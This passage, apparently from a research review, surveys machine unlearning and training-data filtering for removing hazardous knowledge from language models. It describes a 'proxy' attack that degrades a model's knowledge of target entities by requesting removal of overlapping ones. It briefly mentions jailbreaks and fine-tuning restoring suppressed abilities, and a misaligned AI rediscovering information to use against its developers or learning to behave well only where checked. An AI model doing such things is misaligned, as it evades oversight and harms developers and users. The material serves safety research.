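5. Fine-tune on most of the removed items and test the rest, in more than one format. Give a retrained model the same fine-tuning.
6. If the content returns, retrain the model or distil it into a fresh network, then repeat the checks.

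## When the unwanted content is only vaguely defined

Most of these checks need a forget set because they involve retraining a model without it. A hospital can list the scans it wants removed, but a developer who wants to remove "dangerous knowledge", "toxicity" or "manipulation" from a language model has no such list and may be unable to say exactly what belongs on it. Difficulty and memorisation scores can be computed without a list, but using them to create one works only if the unwanted examples are the hard or memorised ones.

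### Memorised is not the same as unwanted

What a model has learned can be memorised or general, and it can be wanted or unwanted. All four combinations exist:

| | Wanted | Unwanted |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised | A rare true fact, such as the name of a small company's chief executive | A private phone number from a single forum post |
| General | Grammar | A hazardous skill built from ordinary science, such as growing a dangerous pathogen |

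A developer needs to separate unwanted knowledge from wanted knowledge (the columns of this table), but a memorisation score only separates memorised knowledge from knowledge that many training documents support (the rows). Deleting everything the model memorised would remove both the phone number and the chief executive's name. The curvature edit lost rare facts in this way. The deletion would also leave the hazardous skill in place, because thousands of textbooks and papers support it.

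*Deep Forgetting & Unlearning for Safely-Scoped LLMs* (scasper, 2023) lists three kinds of content that developers might want to remove: facts, such as the steps for making a weapon; tendencies, such as dishonesty; and skills, such as writing certain kinds of code. A model may have learned a fact from a handful of documents, but it could learn to manipulate people from novels, advertisements, negotiation advice and warnings about fraud. It also needs much of the same understanding to notice when someone else is being manipulative.

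A commenter on scasper's post explains that if particular documents contained the hazardous knowledge, a developer could delete them before training. Removal is harder, the commenter says, when a model learns to carry out cyberattacks from computer science textbooks that are each harmless on their own.

### How many unwanted examples a difficulty score finds

Suppose 1,000 of a dataset's 100,000 examples are unwanted, and a developer flags the hardest 5,000. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are unwanted. Recall is the share of unwanted examples that the developer flags. The table compares two invented cases, one where most unwanted examples are hard and one where difficulty is unrelated to whether an example is unwanted.

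| | Random wrong labels | Hazardous science |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted examples flagged | 800 | 50 |
| Wanted examples flagged | 4,200 | 4,950 |
| Precision | 16% | 1% |
| Recall | 80% | 5% |
| Unwanted examples missed | 200 | 950 |

With the wrong labels, a flagged example is 16 times as likely to be unwanted as an average one. The score is useful here because a person can check the 5,000 flagged examples much faster than all 100,000. But deleting every flagged example unchecked would remove more than five wanted examples for every unwanted one.

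For the hazardous science, the score is no better than chance. The 5% of the dataset that the developer flagged contains about 50 of the 1,000 unwanted examples, as would a random 5%. Flagging more examples doesn't help, because catching 800 of the unwanted ones would mean flagging about 80,000. The score can do worse than chance if the unwanted examples are unusually easy, as poisoned images with a shared trigger are.

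A developer can tell which case applies by reading 200 flagged examples chosen at random. About 32 should be unwanted in the first case and about two in the second. But this works only if the reader can recognise an unwanted example.

If such readers exist, a filter trained on their judgements will probably work better than any difficulty score. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a filter for hazardous biology with a precision of 44% at a recall of 98%. If it performed as well on this dataset, it would flag about 2,230 examples, of which about 980 would be unwanted and the other 1,250 would be worth keeping.

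### Why success is hard to define

Without a forget set, developers have no retrained model to aim for. They could train a model on filtered data and use it as the target, but a stricter filter would give a different target. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) expect developers to redefine the target repeatedly as they discover new ways a harmful ability can appear.

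In practice, a benchmark often serves as the definition, which creates its own problems. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology that could be relevant to weapons. Each question has four options, so random guessing should score 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. A model could therefore lose all its hazardous knowledge and still seem to have kept some. The researchers dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868 questions.

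People also disagree about borderline content. Developers need the details of a software vulnerability to repair it, but attackers can use the same details to exploit it. The skills for culturing a pathogen can be used to make both vaccines and weapons. Toxicity filters can hurt the people they are supposed to protect. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) note in *Gradient Routing* that automated filters can remove valuable text from marginalised groups.

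Suppose two reviewers each mark 1,000 examples as unwanted and agree on 600. By the second reviewer's standard, a method that perfectly removes the first reviewer's list wrongly removes 400 examples and misses another 400, and measuring the network cannot show which reviewer is right.

Even with an agreed list of what to remove, a model might still be able to infer the removed knowledge from what it retains. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that reconstructs a security exploit by combining basic programming concepts. Relearning tests like Deeb and Roger's are little help in detecting this, because they use facts that can't be inferred from one another. For hazardous skills, inference is the main worry, and it presumably gets worse as models get better at reasoning.

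### The case for removing knowledge anyway

scasper argues that language models "should only know only what they need to". In this view, ordinary safety training is a thin layer over abilities that the model still has. Jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round the training) can bring those abilities back, and in some experiments fine-tuning on as few as ten examples did so. A model that lacks an ability can't be tricked into using it. This protects even against failures that nobody foresaw, which scasper considers one of the main reasons for removal.

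Under the demanding standard that scasper proposes, a model without knowledge of bioterrorism should fail a test on making new pathogens, even if the tester uses a rare language, a jailbreak or a little fine-tuning. It should still be of little help when given the relevant papers. It should also be safer than the same model instructed to pretend that it lacks this knowledge, and it should still pass a school biology exam.

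Some supporters also want to remove information that a misaligned AI system could use against its developers. They accept that a system might rediscover some of it, but if the system has to reason in writing to do so, people monitoring that reasoning might notice. Supporters don't expect this to work against a system far more intelligent than people, because the more intelligent a system is, the more of the removed information it could work out for itself.

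Another group of researchers thinks removal fails largely because it is too crude. A model can stop completing "The capital of France is" with "Paris" by forgetting that fact, by forgetting what "capital" means, or by forgetting that a noun often follows "is". When researchers made a language model unlearn the French capital, it also unlearned that Rome is the capital of Italy, about 75% as strongly. Much of the apparent forgetting was therefore damage to something more general than that fact, and further training on almost any related text could repair it.

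One remedy is to change a weight only if doing so raises the loss on the unwanted text without also raising the loss on ordinary text. Under the coherent gradients hypothesis, this protects the gradient directions that many examples share. It should work well for removing a fact with few connections to other knowledge, but if a skill consists mostly of shared directions, there may be few weights left to change.

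The same researchers hope to remove tendencies such as deceptiveness before reinforcement learning begins, because a reward can only strengthen behaviour that the model sometimes shows. One objection is that a developer who can recognise deception well enough to remove it could penalise it instead. If some deception is hard to recognise, the model might learn to behave well only where checking is easy. Even with better removal methods, developers would still have to specify what to remove.

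### The critics' doubts

Barez and colleagues think privacy is the most promising use of unlearning, because the aim there is to remove specific, identifiable data. They doubt that unlearning can control what a model is able to do. Abilities arise from combinations of many pieces of knowledge, so there may be no particular piece to delete.

They also warn that removal can weaken other safeguards. A model without knowledge of security vulnerabilities might write code that contains them, or fail to detect dangerous requests. When removal requests arrive one after another, each removal adds to the damage from earlier ones.

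These are serious objections, but Barez and colleagues mostly argue from how models work in general. They suggest, for instance, that a model which has lost one route to a dangerous chemical might find another that is harder to detect, but they report no experiment in which that happened. They do show that deleting documents can't guarantee that a model lacks an ability. Experiments can measure how much harder deletion makes it to misuse a model, which is a separate question.

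### Removing one thing can remove another

Experiments also provide good evidence that removal can damage knowledge nobody asked to remove. A language model represents more things than it has separate directions for, so the representations overlap. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, show that someone could exploit this overlap. In their "proxy" attack, the attacker damages a model's knowledge of one entity by asking the provider to remove knowledge of others.

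To find suitable proxies, the researchers put each entity's name into the same set of prompts and recorded the model's internal activity at every layer. They rescaled the activity to remove patterns shared by all entities, then compared pairs of entities by cosine similarity. A pair counted as overlapping if the similarity reached 0.9 in at least one layer, even if the two entities were unrelated in meaning.

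Li and colleagues then removed the proxies from two language models of 7 and 8 billion weights, using gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation. Another model graded answers to questions such as "What is X?" on a scale from 0 to 1. The targets' average score fell by 0.331, although no request had named them. The score for unrelated entities fell by 0.082. Removing the same number of randomly chosen entities lowered the targets' score by only 0.052. In the worst case, the score for certain demographic groups fell from 0.850 to 0.281.

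The random requests matched the attack in size, but not in how thoroughly the model forgot the requested entities, so overlap may not explain the whole difference. Both removal methods are also relatively crude. Still, the gap is large, and the attack still worked, though less well, when the proxies were picked with a smaller model from the same family. The damage could therefore also happen by accident, when an honest user's request overlaps with something important.

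They also tested a repair meant to restore the damaged entities while keeping the requested ones suppressed. For general facts in the larger model, after gradient ascent, the repair raised the damaged entities' score from 0.498 to 0.800, close to the original 0.842. But the score for the entities meant to be removed also rose, from 0.377 to 0.590, recovering nearly half of what they had lost.

A request to remove "dangerous biology" covers thousands of entities, rather than the single entity covered by a request to remove a person, and the representation of each one overlaps with those of a different set of other entities. Testing a random sample of other knowledge would mostly miss the damage that removal does to it, just as the damage to couches didn't show up in average accuracy in the image experiments. A developer should test the entities whose representations overlap most with the removed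 ones, even if they seem unrelated.

### Starting from the model's mistakes

Recognising a bad answer is often easier than defining a category of bad training data. In *Repairing Neural Networks by Leaving the Right Past Behind*, Tanno, Pradier and colleagues (2022) therefore start with a set of the model's errors and look for the training examples that caused them.

They first train the model a little further on the correct answers to those errors. A penalty based on the Fisher information keeps the weights from moving far in directions where the loss curves sharply, so that the model doesn't lose its other abilities. Each training example $z$ then gets the score

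$$r(z) = \log p(z \mid \hat\theta) - \log p(z \mid \hat\theta_{+F})$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the example's label, $\hat\theta$ is the original set of weights, and $\hat\theta_{+F}$ is the set after training on the errors $F$. Suppose that a photograph of a cat has the label "dog", and the probability of "dog" falls from 0.9 to 0.3 once the model has learned the right answers. The score is $\log(0.9/0.3) \approx 1.1$, so this example conflicts with the correct answers. If a correctly labelled cat goes from 0.8 to 0.9, its score is about −0.12 and it stays. The last step raises the loss on the highest-scoring examples, with the same kind of penalty to protect everything else.

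Tanno and colleagues tested the method on small classifiers for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. They used half of the errors to find the causes and kept the other half to check whether the repair worked on new cases. When they swapped labels between similar classes, such as cats and dogs, most of the top-ranked causes were mislabelled examples. On the digits, removing about 1,000 of the top-ranked examples fixed more errors than removing every wrong label, so some correctly labelled examples were also causing errors.

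Another of their experiments suggests that difficulty can be a poor proxy. They added heavy visual noise to 30% of the images in four classes, about 12% of the training set. The method selected few of these images, even though they were obviously unusual. Removing the examples it did select gave the best repair, while removing all the noisy images and retraining fixed few of the errors in those classes. Many of the selected examples were ambiguous pictures from other classes, such as badly written digits or close-ups of vehicles. The strangest examples in a dataset may therefore be harmless, and scoring examples by their effects can reveal this.

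The approach depends on people recognising errors and supplying correct answers, so it works best where the right answer is clear. It also covers only failures someone has already seen. If a language model explains how to grow a pathogen, tracing the causes of that failure might lead to ordinary microbiology textbooks, and deleting those would be hard to justify.

### Filtering the training data

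A developer training a model from scratch can try to keep a topic out from the start. O'Brien and colleagues did this for biology that might help someone make a weapon. They defined the topic using 24,453 scientific documents that the makers of WMDP had collected. A language model extracted a blocklist of key terms from these documents. The filter let through any document with fewer than two of the terms, which was about 92% of the total. A small classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents could then sort the rest. The whole process took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

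The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. The strictest filter used only the blocklist and removed about 8% of the documents in the main training phase. The researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little. Even so, scores on general knowledge and common sense did not appear to decline, and the models did no better than chance on hazardous questions they answered without seeing the options.

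It was also hard to restore the missing knowledge to the filtered models by fine-tuning. After 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of relevant papers, they still had less of it than the unfiltered model. Fine-tuning had typically undone methods applied after training within a few hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues admit that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run many more, but they think good training material would be hard to obtain. The WMDP documents and questions cost over $200,000 to make.

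Filtering removes knowledge from a model, but the model can still use that knowledge if the prompt supplies it. When the prompt contained a paper's abstract, the filtered models answered questions about the paper nearly as well as the unfiltered one did. A second safeguard, which scrambles the model's internal activity on hazardous text, prevented the models from using the abstract this way. But no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and put the text in the prompt.

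Some supporters of removal had suggested teaching a model false facts, so that it could not tell which of its beliefs were true. O'Brien and colleagues tried adding false biology to the training data, but this often raised the filtered models' test scores. They suspect that text that resembled biology taught the models to guess better.

Filtering works much less well for toxicity. Models trained on data without toxic text were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning, and were sometimes easier to trick than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of the documents, so removing those documents leaves a gap in what the model knows. Being rude or going along with a harmful request doesn't require precise knowledge, and a model may need to train on some examples of bad behaviour to recognise and refuse it. This is still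 a hypothesis, but it fits the four-way table well. Deleting documents works when few documents support the content, even if each is easy to learn.

### Routing a topic into removable weights

A filter has no effect on the documents it misses. Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced, can handle some of these documents because it trains the model on the unwanted topic but confines what the model learns to a part that the developer can delete. It is related to memorisation sinks, but uses topic labels to determine which weights to update.

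In their main test, the researchers added extra neurons to a small language model and trained it on children's stories. They treated any story that mentioned forests, trees or woodland as unwanted, which covered about a fifth of the total. For selected words in the stories labelled as unwanted, training mainly updated the extra neurons. The researchers then deleted those neurons and briefly fine-tuned the model on other stories.

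Filtering was the most robust method when every forest story was labelled. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more of the topic than filtering did, even after retraining on 64 forest stories. But it also worsened the model's performance on the other stories, and the drop grew with the amount of text routed.

This happens because of an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Training on the labelled stories creates features for the topic in the removable neurons. Those neurons are also active when the model trains on an unlabelled forest story, so the other weights have less to learn, as with memorisation sinks. An alternative method, in which two sets of neurons never processed the same story, failed unless every forest story was labelled.

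Absorption can extend beyond the labelled words. In another model, Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to a single internal direction, but the model came to represent words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" there too. They then tried a vaguer target in a model with 0.7 billion weights, routing 20 words related to virology, such as "virus", "genome" and "vaccine". Deleting the chosen neurons at first harmed the model's performance more on ordinary web text than on hazardous biology. After a short repair and retraining on two biology examples, the loss was 0.182 higher than at the start on hazardous biology and 0.032 higher on ordinary text. Excluding the 20 words from the calculation barely changed the increase on hazardous biology, so the model had lost more than the ability to predict those words.

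Shilov and colleagues improved the technique and called their version selective gradient masking. It treats text in three ways:

- Text labelled as unwanted passes through the whole model but updates only the removable weights.
- Some of the text labelled as wanted passes through the model with the removable weights set to zero, so that the rest learns to work without them.
- All other text trains the whole model normally.

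The first experiment used a model with 64 million weights, trained on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted content. Tolerance of labelling errors was measured by leakage, which is the number of Spanish tokens an ordinary model would need to train on to predict Spanish as well as the model does after deletion, divided by the number of unlabelled Spanish tokens. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, was unlabelled. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, so leakage was about 0.007. It stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. With filtering, leakage is always 1, because the model learns normally from every document the filter misses.

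Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. That trend is encouraging, but Spanish is an unusually easy target because almost every sentence can be recognised by its words, which isn't true of text about harmful uses of ordinary chemistry.

In a more realistic test on Wikipedia, Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million weights and tried to remove biology, using Wikipedia's automatic topic labels. These labels miss some of the biology because articles on other subjects also contain it. At the same level of general performance, selective gradient masking left the model worse at biology than either of two filters did. It needed about 5–6% more computation than ordinary training to reach the same general performance. The table shows how much fine-tuning each model needed to match the biology performance of a model trained on everything.

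| Method | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Scrambling internal activity after training | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtering out medicine, chemistry and environment as well | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

The large difference in robustness is between removing knowledge after training and controlling what the model learns during training. Masking was only slightly more robust than the weaker filter, but it left the model with more knowledge of medicine and chemistry than the stricter filter did.

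Both forms of routing need the unwanted examples to have something in common, which is the opposite of what memorisation scores need. This similarity causes the network to store what it learns from unlabelled examples in the same removable weights as the labelled ones. There is no reason to expect this for a randomly mislabelled photograph. Routing therefore suits the general, unwanted content in the four-way table, if someone can label a representative sample of it. Where the unwanted skill consists of the same knowledge that wanted tasks use, Cloud and colleagues expect routing to improve the trade-off between removing the skill and preserving those tasks, but not to eliminate it.

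The evidence consists mostly of measurements of how well small models predict text. Shilov and colleagues say their models were too small for meaningful tests of dangerous abilities, and they expect that a user could still supply the missing knowledge in a prompt. They also point out that one training run produces two usable models, one with the removable weights and one without. A developer could give the full version to vetted medical researchers and release the other to the public. That would ease some of the disagreement over borderline content, but someone would still have to decide who counts as vetted.
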